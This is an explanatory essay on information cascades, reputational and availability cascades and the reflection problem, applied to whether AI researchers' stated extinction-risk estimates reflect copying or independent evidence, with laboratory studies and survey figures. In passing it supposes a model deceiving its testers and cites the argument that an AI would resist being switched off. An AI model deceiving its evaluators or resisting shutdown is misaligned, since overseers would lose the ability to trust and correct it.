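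People can also make the opposite mistake and assume too much copying. In a model that Bohren published in 2016, some people watch others and some do not, and nobody can tell which people are watching. If people greatly underestimate how many are watching, they can become certain of a falsehood. If they greatly overestimate it, they dismiss even a long run of agreement as copying, and their opinions fluctuate forever. They reliably reach the truth only if their estimate is roughly right. Somebody who dismisses every expert warning about AI as groupthink may be overestimating how much the experts copy one another.

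### Waiting for someone else to speak

The doctors had to choose when their turn came, but a scientist worried about AI can wait, and those with the weakest evidence have the most to gain by waiting.

In Zhang's 1997 model, everyone knows how good their own evidence is but not how good anyone else's is. The better a person's evidence, the sooner they act if nobody else has. After a delay, the best-informed person acts and everyone else follows at once. The whole rush rests on one person's evidence, as it did when 200 colleagues followed the prize-winning scientist. A rush that follows a long wait rests on weaker evidence than one that follows a short wait, because someone with excellent evidence would have acted early.

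Other people's inaction can also be discouraging. In Chamley and Gale's 1994 model, some people have an opportunity to invest, and more of them have it when conditions are good. Each person with an opportunity watches how many others invest. If few do, the rest infer that few had the opportunity, which suggests that conditions are poor, and they may give up. People wait longer than is good for the group because everyone would like somebody else to go first.

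Yet a long silence followed by a rush can occur without blind copying. In a model by Caplin and Leahy, also from 1994, firms keep receiving private evidence about their projects but carry on as before for a long time, until many of them cancel at about the same moment. They make the right choice because they have accumulated so much evidence by then. The cluster of AI warnings in 2026 could have arisen either way, and to tell which, an onlooker needs to know what people learned during the quiet period.

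### When everyone consults the same AI

People who share an adviser can agree without watching each other. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models financial analysts who take turns recommending a stock. Some have separate private evidence, while the others all consult the same AI and receive the same answer. Everyone sees the recommendations but not who used the AI.

Analysts who use the AI tend to agree, so runs of identical recommendations become more common. But later analysts know this and discount such runs, because they may be a single answer repeated. Wang worked out which effect is stronger at different levels of AI accuracy.

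If the AI is less accurate than an analyst's own evidence, its users start following the crowd before other analysts do, and the public never learns the AI's output. When more than half of the analysts use it, wrong cascades become more common than in the 1992 model. When only a few do, wrong cascades can become rarer, because suspicion of the AI keeps other analysts using their own evidence for longer.

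A very accurate AI produces a different result. If each independent analyst is 70% accurate, "very accurate" means above about 84.5%, which is how often two analysts are right when they agree. An AI user's choice eventually reveals the AI's answer and everyone follows it, so the crowd is right exactly as often as the AI. If that is 90% of the time, the crowd does better than the 75% of the original cascade but much worse than a large group could do by pooling its evidence.

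Between these two cases, a more accurate AI can make a wrong cascade more likely, because people need fewer independent confirmations before they all stop using their own evidence. In Wang's example, with one analyst in ten using the AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by three or four percentage points at certain levels of AI accuracy. The AI must then become four or five percentage points more accurate to bring that chance back down to its earlier level.

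Wang's model concerns stocks, but people can also ask chatbots about extinction, and the language models that Kauk questioned mostly gave similar answers. If a thousand people each privately asked a chatbot and adopted its answer, they would agree closely even in a secret ballot, because secrecy stops people from copying each other but doesn't make opinions from a shared source independent.

### What people did in the laboratory

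In a laboratory, an experimenter knows everyone's private signal and can see who ignored it. Anderson and Holt ran the best-known early test in 1997. Six people in turn guessed which of two urns the experimenters had chosen. Before guessing, each person privately drew one ball, which indicated the right urn two times in three, and heard all the earlier guesses. Cascades formed, and Anderson and Holt concluded that their data supported the theory.

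But the participants did not behave quite as the theory predicts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that people in Anderson and Holt's cascades whose ball contradicted the crowd went against the crowd more than 25% of the time. Nearly 5% of those whose ball agreed with the crowd also went against it.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much evidence a follower provides. If they are 25% and 5%, a person in a cascade joins the crowd about 88% of the time when the crowd is right and 82% when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.08, compared with 2 for someone who judges independently and 1 for a follower in the 1992 model. About nine such followers provide as much evidence as one independent judgement. A defector's ratio is about 1.6 in the other direction, which is enough to cancel out nearly six followers.

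Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that people were calculating probabilities. In their experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than correct reasoning did. In short experiments, the rule and correct reasoning often lead to the same choice, so a run of agreement can look like a cascade when people are only following their own signals.

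Goeree and colleagues used much longer sequences, of 20 or 40 people, at Caltech and UCLA in 2002 and 2003. Participants earned $1.00 for a right guess and 10 cents for a wrong one. The theory predicts that nearly every sequence will settle into one permanent cascade, but only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of the 116 sequences of 40 did so. Most cascades collapsed after a few people, and new ones formed. In 84% of the breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so the breaks carried information. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21% of the time, whereas a right cascade was followed by a wrong one less than 6% of the time.

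Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments and found a similar reluctance to follow. A person who wants to be right as often as possible should abandon her own signal once the odds that it is wrong exceed 1 to 1. The average participant did so only when the odds exceeded 2 to 1. Weizsäcker calculated that when following others was the better choice, participants earned 53% of what they could have, little more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

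This threshold fits a striking pattern in Goeree and colleagues' results. Suppose the first two people make the same guess, each following their own ball, and the third draws a contrary one. How likely the third person's ball is to be wrong depends on how accurate the balls are:

| Accuracy of each ball | Odds that the third person's ball is wrong | Sequences with one unbroken cascade |
|---|---|---|
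| 5/9 | 1.25 to 1 | 5 of 172 (3%) |
| 6/9 | 2 to 1 | 20 of 150 (13%) |
| 3/4 | 3 to 1 | 28 of 30 (93%) |

The last row comes from a single extra session with sequences of 20, so its 93% is less certain than the other figures. Still, people seem to form lasting cascades when their signals are fairly good and to trust themselves when their signals are poor. If AI researchers behave the same way, and their private evidence about extinction is weak, they probably copy less than the 1992 theory predicts.

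Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' accuracy from the data even though the experimenters had announced it, which could make people look less rational than they were. But their own analysis also found that people follow others only when the reward for doing so is large enough. March later found in experiments that long laboratory cascades accumulate substantial public information, which raises participants' earnings, as one would expect if followers sometimes break from the cascade.

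Most of these experiments record only what people chose, so the experimenter has to guess what would have changed their minds. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) asked participants directly. Each participant would receive a number between −10 and 10 and had to guess whether everyone's numbers added up to more than zero. Before seeing their own number, participants stated a cut-off above which they would guess "positive". Somebody who set it at −10 would guess "positive" whatever their number was, and so was in a cascade. Somebody who set it at −6 would probably follow the crowd too, but a number below −6 would have changed the guess. A survey about AI could similarly ask researchers to say in advance which test results would lower or raise their p(doom). An answer of "none" would be the equivalent of a cut-off at −10.

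Students guessing about urns may be a poor guide to experts with careers at stake. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2007) compared students with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade in the same experiment, over more than 1,500 decisions. The professionals were better at judging the quality of public signals, which is the skill needed to tell a well-informed leader from a lucky one. But experienced people still sometimes ignore their own evidence. In Cipriani and Guarino's trading experiment with 32 finance professionals, about 20% of decisions belonged to cascades.

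Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated that trading experiment with four language models released in 2024 and 2025. Depending on the set-up, only 0–9% of the models' decisions belonged to cascades, and in those cases the models traded against the market trend. They relied on their private signals even when learning from the market would have been more profitable. These models are now old, and the results do not contradict Wang's concern, because an AI that never copies anyone can still give a million users the same answer.

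The laboratory results also offer some support for naive counting. Eyster and Rabin cite an analysis by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which more participants resembled the naive type than any other. Kübler and Weizsäcker also found that longer cascades were more stable, as did Goeree and colleagues. Either of two explanations could produce this stability. Followers may sometimes break from the herd, in which case a long unbroken run is better evidence than a short one and people are right to trust it more. Or followers may be treating each other's choices as independent evidence, in which case their confidence grows much faster than their accuracy.

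### The revised signs of a cascade

The 1992 model suggests four things to look for in a crowd that might be copying. All four survive, but in a different form:

| Sign | In the 1992 model | After the later work |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility to small shocks | One contrary public signal can change the next person's choice | Careful followers are fragile, but naive followers become harder to move as the crowd grows |
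| Dependence on public signals | Everyone follows the first few choices | Naive followers give the earliest speakers far too much weight, and a shared adviser can produce agreement without any copying |
| Sequential timing | People choose one after another, in a fixed order | People who can wait may stay silent for a long time and then rush |
| Gaps between private and public opinion | Identical choices hide different private evidence | Stated probabilities and cut-offs can reveal the difference, but naive followers sincerely believe what the crowd believes |

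The role of fragility changes the most, because it is no longer a necessary sign of a cascade. If people drop their concern about AI after one mildly reassuring result, they may well have been in a cascade of the kind described in 1992. If they stay concerned after several such results, they may have plenty of separate evidence, or they may have mistaken many people who were following others for independent sources. Asking them where their confidence came from would help distinguish these two cases, because people with separate evidence can describe it, while naive followers will mostly point to how many others agree.

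## What separates a cascade from its rivals

An observation is evidence of a cascade only to the extent that it would be less likely under other explanations. Suppose AI researchers report much more worry in a survey than they did a year earlier, and many of them mention famous scientists who had already spoken out. An information cascade could produce this pattern, but so could one alarming test result that everybody read in the same week, or researchers finally feeling free to admit worries they had held for years.

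In *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008) distinguish cases in which investors act alike because they affect one another from "mere clustering", in which they react independently to the same outside influence. They also warn against treating every sudden shift as folly, because behaviour can change sharply when important news arrives.

### Separate evidence, shared events and shared arguments

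The simplest alternative to copying is that people reach the same view from separate evidence. For example, one researcher might catch a model deceiving its testers, while another finds that a safety technique stops working on larger models. These people should become concerned at different times, each after learning something, and should be able to give different reasons. A reassuring result about deception would not affect the evidence about the safety technique, so it would be unlikely to change the whole group's view. People would also have little reason to express different views in public and in private.

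A common shock is one event that gives many people the same new evidence at once, such as the release of a far more capable model. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argue in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that a cascade needs people who respond at different points, some at the first hint of trouble and others only after many have joined in. If everybody responded equally readily, new information would instead produce "a sudden collective shift by independent actors". In practice, concern may also spread gradually after a common shock, because people read the news on different days. It would therefore help to find people who learned of the event before they could see anyone else's reaction. If they became as concerned as everyone else, they were not copying.

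Agreement after a common shock is usually weaker support for a belief than agreement based on separate evidence. The event is one piece of evidence however many people saw it, and if it was misleading, it may have misled them all. But each person still had to judge what it meant, and those judgements can be partly independent.

People may also share a concern about AI because they have met the same arguments. Many have read, for example, that an AI system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off. Each reader who examines this argument and accepts it adds some evidence that it contains no obvious mistake, but all of them may overlook the same subtle one. Like people in a cascade, these readers depend on public material, but they respond to its content rather than to who endorses it. An experimenter could separate the two influences by showing some people the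 argument without its endorsers' names and others the names without the argument. Concern that rests on the argument should also fall when somebody refutes a premise, even if no famous person has changed their mind.

### Agreeing to protect a reputation

In a reputational cascade, people voice the prevailing view to protect their standing, whatever they believe. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers may copy one another's investments for this reason and ignore good information of their own. Ottaviani and Sørensen later corrected part of the argument.

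Half of all managers are smart, with evidence that is 90% accurate, and the other half have evidence that is only 50% accurate. Nobody knows who is which, including the managers themselves, so any given manager's evidence has to be treated as 70% accurate. A project has a 55% chance of success. Success would earn the owners $1 million and failure would cost them $2 million.

Ann's favourable evidence raises the chance of success to 74%, so she invests. Bob can make the same investment for his own company, but his evidence is unfavourable. It cancels Ann's and returns the chance of success to 55%. His owners would then lose $350,000 on average if he invested, so they would want him to refuse.

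But Bob wants employers to think he is smart. If they assumed his choice reflected his evidence, a correct call would raise their estimate of the chance that he is smart from 50% to 64%, and a wrong one would lower it to 17%. Success is slightly more likely than failure, so investing would be better for his reputation, and he would invest whatever his evidence showed.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that this required smart managers to make similar mistakes, so that a manager who made the same mistake as others could still look smart. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it can happen even when managers' errors are independent, as in the example. They also found that reputational and informational motives can lead to the same choices, for instance when success and failure matter equally to the owners. In such cases, an observer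 who sees only the choices can't tell which motive produced them.

Private opinion can distinguish an information cascade from a reputational one. In an information cascade, Bob thinks following Ann is right, whereas in the reputational example he thinks the investment is bad and makes it anyway. A scientist who considers extinction a remote possibility might likewise sign a warning if colleagues would think less of a refusal. Kuran and Sunstein add that people may conform before there is any pressure, which they call buying "reputational insurance". For example, an official who considers a chemical spill harmless may express concern in case the public later decides it was dangerous.

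One respected dissenter can have a large effect on such a consensus, even though evidence about the danger may have little. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people often repeated an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everybody before them had given it. They did this much less often when one other person gave a different answer.

Some dissent can also survive indefinitely. *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* (Neill, 2005) distinguishes people who respond to the number of earlier choices from people who respond to the share of the population making each choice. Growing numbers eventually outweigh almost everyone's private preference, but a share cannot exceed 100%, so people with strong preferences may hold out. Neill also shows how most people can end up choosing something that most of them dislike, because each takes the others' behaviour as sincere.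 This is pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what most of them privately think.

### When people stop hiding their views

Preference falsification means publicly misrepresenting one's private opinion because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea and used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 were such a surprise. Opposition can be widespread for years while hardly anyone shows it, then become public very quickly.

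Ten researchers could all privately believe that AI might cause extinction but fear ridicule for saying so. If the first will speak alone, the second once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, all ten will speak within days. If the second is slightly more timid and waits for two colleagues, only the first will speak. The researchers' beliefs are the same in both cases, but all ten appear worried in the first case and only one does in the second.

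The public record of the talkative laboratory looks much like a cascade because people speak one after another, each responding to those before. But they are learning that it is safe to speak, which is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Their statements reveal opinions they already held, so their agreement can be strong evidence if they formed those opinions separately. A reassuring technical result would not necessarily affect them more than anyone else, but new penalties for speaking could silence them again. If concern becomes the respectable view, later speakers may be professing concern they don't feel.

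### Vivid events and interested promoters

An availability cascade combines copying and social pressure with the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. According to Kuran and Sunstein, the process usually begins with a striking event. People talk about it, which makes the danger easier to recall and so seem more probable, and this leads to more talk. Some people join in because they are persuaded, and others because they don't want to seem callous by staying silent.

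Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a chemical waste dump. One resident, Barbara Quimby, wept before television cameras, although she had never analysed a water sample and knew of the danger only from acquaintances and the news. Kuran and Sunstein accept that she was sincere, and they stress that beliefs acquired this way can run very deep. They contrast the fear of waste dumps with how little people worry about deer, which caused about 500,000 car collisions and 100 deaths in the United States in 1996 but received far less coverage. One person repeating a claim can have a similar effect to several people agreeing on it, because hearing the claim again makes it easier to recall.

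Concern produced by an availability cascade should rise after vivid events and heavy coverage, even when the events provide little information about extinction. It may fade when coverage declines, but Kuran and Sunstein think a mistaken belief can also last indefinitely if people keep reinforcing it. Since the cascade changes private beliefs as well as public statements, an anonymous poll might still find plenty of concern.

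People with a stake in the outcome can set off such a process deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs. They include activists, companies, officials and journalists, and their motives may be selfish or altruistic. Some critics accuse AI companies of promoting fear to make their products seem powerful, while others accuse safety organisations of doing so to attract donations. If promotion is the main cause, concern should rise after campaigns and among the audiences they reached. It should also weaken when people learn who paid for the message, just as listeners would discount a chemical manufacturers' spokesman's claim that a waste dump was safe.

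A promoter's statement is weak evidence if the promoter would have made it whether or not it was true. Suppose a campaign group would issue a warning with probability 95% if a system were dangerous and 90% if it were safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Now suppose an employee with a valuable job would warn the public with probability 10% if the system were dangerous and 2% if it were safe. That ratio is 5. A promoter may still be right, and Kuran and Sunstein point out that campaigns often draw attention to real, long-neglected problems.

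### Which way the gap runs

Many of these explanations allow private and public opinion to differ, so the size of the gap alone does little to distinguish them. If 80 of 100 researchers endorse a warning in public but only 50 agree with it in an anonymous survey, this suggests conformity. If 30 endorse it in public and 60 agree anonymously, the gap is also 30 points, but it suggests that people are hiding their concern.

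The order in which private concern and public statements change is even more useful. When suppression ends, people start to state publicly a concern they already held in private. When people copy, their private concern grows after prominent statements appear, though under pure conformity it may never grow.

Comparing public and private statements is difficult because people may misrepresent their views differently to different audiences. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a chemical spill to sceptical advisers and exaggerates it to reporters, so that neither statement is sincere. People's actions can also suggest more confidence than they have, even when they are sincere. For example, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may sign a statement calling for action. A fair test compares anonymous and named answers to the same question.

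| Explanation | Fragility | Dependence on public signals | Timing | Private and public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | High among careful followers, low among naive ones | High, on other people's choices | One after another, sometimes in a rush | Public choices look more certain than private beliefs, except among naive followers |
| Separate evidence | Low | Low | Scattered, after individual discoveries | Little gap |
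| Common shock | Low unless the event is discredited | High, on the event itself | Nearly simultaneous | Little gap |
| Same arguments | Low until someone refutes a shared premise | High, on arguments rather than names | Follows contact with the arguments | Little gap |
| Reputational cascade | High if respected people dissent, lower for technical evidence | High, on what others approve of | Builds as the pressure grows | Public concern is stronger |
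| End of suppression | Low unless penalties for speaking return | High for speaking, low for believing | Long silence, then a rush | Private concern comes first and is stronger |
| Availability cascade | Varies, and often depends on coverage | High, on vivid events and repetition | Starts with an event, then builds | Both rise, with some public exaggeration |
| Promotion | High if the campaign stops or loses credibility | High, on campaign messages | Follows campaigns | Promoters may exaggerate, but their audience is often sincere |

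Every explanation except separate evidence involves some dependence on public signals, so finding it rules out very little. A rush of statements is also weak evidence. Private concern that clearly predates the statements helps much more in telling the explanations apart, although people may still have copied their private opinions from one another.

### The reflection problem

Even excellent records of who became concerned and when may not reveal whether people influenced each other. Manski called this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, he compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. The image might cause the person's movements, the person might cause the image's, or both might respond to something else. More observation would not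 show which explanation was right to someone who knew nothing about mirrors.

Economists call it an endogenous effect when people behave in a certain way because others in their group do. Correlated effects arise when members of a group behave alike because they have similar characteristics or face similar circumstances. A simplified version of Manski's equation shows why the two are hard to separate:

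person's concern = β × group's average concern + contribution of the person's own evidence

Here β measures the strength of influence. Zero means that people ignore the group, and 0.5 means that each extra point of average concern adds half a point to every member's concern. Averaging the equation over the group gives, for β below 1,

group's average concern = average contribution of evidence ÷ (1 − β)

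Suppose the average p(doom) is 30% in one laboratory and 10% in another. If β, the strength of mutual influence, is 0, evidence contributes 30 points in the first laboratory and 10 in the second. If β is 0.5, evidence contributes 15 and 5 points, and mutual influence doubles these to 30 and 10. Both values of β fit the averages exactly, so the averages alone are not enough to choose between them.

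A careless analysis can make people seem to influence each other when they don't. If a researcher fits a straight line to predict each person's concern from their group's average, the slope is always exactly 1. This happens even if the people have never spoken to each other, because the researcher calculated the averages from their own answers.

Measuring each person's evidence can help separate a cascade from its rivals. Two people in the same laboratory face the same group average, so differences between them show how much their own evidence matters. Comparing laboratories then shows whether any difference is left for influence to explain. This works only if evidence varies both within and between laboratories and the researcher already knows who listens to whom. In the 1991 working-paper version of the article, Manski proved that data on behaviour alone cannot reveal people's reference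 groups. An employee of one laboratory may pay more attention to friends at another, or to strangers online.

The working paper lists two kinds of evidence besides records of behaviour: randomised experiments and people's own explanations of why they act as they do. Field researchers have either run experiments or found unusual situations in which they knew exactly what each person could see.

### Kidneys, songs and software

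When a dead donor's kidney becomes available, the American transplant system offers it to compatible patients one at a time, in an order set by published rules. A patient who receives an offer knows that everyone ahead in the queue has refused the kidney, but not why. Patients have little time and hardly any chance to talk to one another, and they don't gain admiration by accepting a kidney that others want. The queue therefore rules out rival explanations for repeated refusals, such as discussion among patients or a desire for approval.

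In *The Sound of Silence*, Zhang (2009) analysed 9,384 decisions by 338 patients offered kidneys in a large Texas district. Patients accepted only 2.9% of offers, and the average accepted kidney went to the 34th person in the queue. The data included 58 pairs of kidneys from the same donors, with identical clinical measurements. In each pair, the kidney accepted earlier in the queue went, on average, to the 30th patient, and the other to the 45th. Sorting the pairs this way made some gap inevitable, and when patients refuse 97% of offers, luck alone could easily produce a gap of 15 places.

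Zhang's statistical results are more convincing. Zhang controlled for the recorded features of patients and kidneys, including time in cold storage, and found that each earlier refusal reduced the odds of acceptance by about 1.4%, so thirty refusals would reduce them by about a third. Bad kidneys are refused more often, so the effect could still have come from defects that every patient knew about but the data didn't include. Zhang modelled that possibility separately and found that learning from earlier refusals explained the decisions better. In simulations, patients used kidneys much more efficiently when they could learn why others had refused them, because the reason may be a poor tissue match that is irrelevant to the next patient.

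In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved the problem by letting the same market develop several times. They invited 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The experimenters randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, so lasting differences between worlds had to come from influence and chance.

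Hits were bigger in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects grew when the experimenters listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008) inverted the popularity rankings, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

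Software rankings offer a natural version of this experiment, because a program's rank can change when its quality has not. Duan, Gu and Whinston reported in 2009 that downloads jumped or dropped when rankings changed, as they would if users followed the crowd. User reviews had no effect on downloads of the most popular product. But people may also choose a highly ranked program simply because they see it first, without believing that other users know better.

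Zhao, Tian and Xue, in *Herding and Software Adoption*, found that people were more likely to stop using apps that had ranked higher, after allowing for the number of downloads. One would expect this if some users had followed the ranking against their own judgement and then discovered that the app did not suit them.

In 2009, Greenberg mapped 242 papers and 675 citations concerning the claim that beta amyloid, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, also injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Authors tended to neglect studies that weakened the claim, papers without new data multiplied its apparent support, and some hypotheses came to be treated as facts merely because later papers cited them as facts. The method shows where support came from, but it cannot show what each author would have believed without the citations.

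### Which designs would work for AI opinion

Citation tracing is the easiest method to apply. A researcher could take a frequently repeated claim, such as a particular probability of extinction, and check whether each mention traces back to a survey, an argument or no source. Many speakers would share sources, as the language models in Kauk's experiment probably did. Private conversations leave no citations, so tracing would miss some of the influence.

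An experimenter could also divide researchers into groups at random, show each person only the earlier answers from their own group, and have one group answer without seeing any. If the groups' answers diverged, influence would be the likely cause. The 2023 survey's 1,321 respondents would provide about 147 people for each of nine groups, enough to detect large effects but probably not small ones. But even the isolated group would have seen years of headlines about AI risk, so the experiment couldn't recreate the conditions of 2012 or show how concern would have grown with different early speakers.

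The spread of concern about AI risk has no natural counterpart to the kidney queue. Scientists choose when to speak, discuss their reasons and can see many colleagues' work. A public statement lists the people who signed it but not those who read it and declined, whereas every patient in the queue knows about every refusal. An experimenter could recreate part of the design by asking people for their views in a random order.

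Opinions about extinction have no download ranking, but a website could randomize which signatories visitors see first. Following up with signatories a year later would be like checking whether people still used the apps they had downloaded. Deceiving people about expert opinion, as experimenters deceived listeners about popularity with the inverted music chart, would be hard to justify on a subject this serious. A study could instead show different groups different selections of genuine expert estimates.

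### Combining two signs

Suppose, in an invented example, that an analyst wants to know whether concern in a group of experts grew through an information cascade or through separate evidence. The analyst looks for two signs:

- Fragility: average concern drops noticeably after one mildly reassuring result.
- Dependence on public signals: average concern rises after a famous scientist issues a warning that contains no new evidence.

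The analyst somehow knows how often these signs appeared in 100 earlier cascades and in 100 earlier cases of separate evidence:

| Signs present | Out of 100 cascades | Out of 100 cases of separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 54 | 12 |
| Fragility only | 6 | 8 |
| Dependence only | 6 | 8 |
| Neither | 34 | 72 |

Fragility appears in 60 cascades and 20 cases of separate evidence, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The ratio for dependence is also 3. These ratios can be multiplied if the two signs occur independently of each other, both among cascades and among cases of separate evidence. If the new group shows both signs, the observations would then be 9 times more probable under a cascade, and an analyst who began at even odds would be 90% confident of one.

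The first row of the table gives the correct ratio, 54 ÷ 12 = 4.5, which corresponds to a confidence of 82%. Multiplying 3 by 3 gives too high a ratio because it treats the two signs as independent within each column. But they tend to occur together even when people have separate evidence, perhaps because some groups follow the news closely and respond to anything in it. Once the analyst has seen that a group is fragile, dependence on public signals is less surprising and multiplies the ratio by only 1.5.

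The mistake can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the group is fragile but shows no dependence on public signals. The absence of dependence has a ratio of 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5. Multiplying this by the ratio of 3 for fragility gives 1.5, which favours a cascade. But the combined ratio from the table is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, which slightly favours separate evidence.

Even with correct arithmetic, the analyst still has to consider other explanations. If both signs appeared in 54 out of 100 information cascades and 50 out of 100 reputational ones, the ratio would be 54 ÷ 50, or 1.08. Seeing both signs would then barely help the analyst tell which kind of cascade had occurred, and it would be more useful to ask the experts the same question anonymously.

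## Are the stated risk estimates fragile?

Even after a thousand doctors had followed Ann and Bob, one discouraging result in a medical journal could still lead the profession to change its mind. If AI risk concern is that fragile, opinion data should show that average concern falls a long way after mildly reassuring news, and that people who are following one another give similar estimates.

The 1992 model gives a rough idea of how far private evidence would move an estimate. Suppose every AI researcher starts from a public estimate of 5% and adds one private signal that is 70% accurate. A worrying signal raises the odds of catastrophe from 1:19 to about 1:8, or 11%, and a reassuring one lowers them to about 1:44, or 2%. To reach an estimate of 70%, a researcher would need private evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 44, equivalent to four or five worrying signals combined.

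### Three surveys, one median

The longest series of risk estimates from AI researchers began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the second and third surveys, which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran in summer 2022 and October 2023. Each time, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences imagined machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. They also estimated when such machines would be possible.

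| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Year by which such machines have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |

In 2023, nearly all respondents also answered one of three more direct questions about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The 1,321 people who received the most general version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the median for each version was either 5% or 10%.

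A median that stays at 5% for seven years suggests that the estimates are stable, but it can hide large changes when people favour round numbers. Suppose 40% of respondents answer below 5%, 20% answer exactly 5% and 40% answer above it. Everybody in the top group could cut their estimate to 5%, and the median would still be 5%. Each survey also reached largely different people, so individual changes of mind in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

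Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and two letters about AI safety attracted wide publicity. Researchers' expected arrival date for the machines described in the surveys moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

This is odd if faster progress is more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because society would have less time to adapt. These experts were a different group from the AI authors, and the catastrophe they considered falls well short of extinction. Still, one might have expected the AI authors' estimates to change. Perhaps other news reassured them, or perhaps few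 of them had based their 5% on anything as specific as a date.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The latest published survey is therefore from October 2023, before most of the events that might have reduced researchers' concern.

In the researcher survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, which may well be true. But a policy preference on one date does not show whether risk estimates have moved. How well the result represents the profession also depends on who received the questionnaire and how many of them replied.

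### The baseline of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom had put a similar question to four groups of experts a few years before the series began. They offered much the same five outcomes, although their imagined machines only had to match a typical human in most professions. Of 549 people, 170 replied, and they gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 18%. This is close to the 16.2% of 2023, and it would be easy to conclude that nothing had changed in a decade. The separate groups suggest otherwise:

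| Group | Share who replied | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 18% |
| Highly cited AI authors | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 6% |

The higher a group's response rate, the higher its estimate. About two-thirds of the sample were conference participants who knew Müller and Bostrom as their hosts. The cited authors and the Greek researchers together averaged only about 7%. Average concern has more than doubled if those two groups are the right comparison for the authors surveyed in 2023, but it has fallen slightly if the whole sample is. The questions also differ, since only the earlier respondents were told to assume that the machines would exist.

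The poll is more useful for showing that sizeable estimates were already common in some circles ten years before the extinction statement.

### From near zero to near certainty

The researchers' 2023 answers were much too scattered to match the herd in the example. Kauk reported that the middle 90% of answers to the general extinction question ranged from 0% to 70%, compared with 2% to 11% in the example. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

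Many individual respondents were also uncertain. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

People copying one famous number would not give estimates this scattered, and people with plenty of good evidence about the same question should not either, unless their evidence differs enormously. Many of them may instead have been guessing.

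Two results suggest a good deal of guessing. One comes from researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, and some could not remember ever thinking about it. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as everyone else's. People who have barely considered a question have hardly any private evidence about it, so 5% may be the number they choose when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

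The estimates also depended on the question's wording. When the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause of the catastrophe, the median was 10%. When it allowed any AI-related cause, the median was 5%, although the broader event cannot be less probable. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Wording affected predicted dates too. Respondents who gave a year for each of several probabilities put a 50% chance of the imagined machines 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away.

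An answer that doubles when the question is reworded is unstable. This instability differs from the fragility of a cascade, because the change in wording gave nobody new information about AI or about their colleagues' opinions.

There are reasons for some of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters differed over whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective action before a catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's population. The answer depends on politics as much as on AI, so two people with the same knowledge of AI could easily disagree about it.

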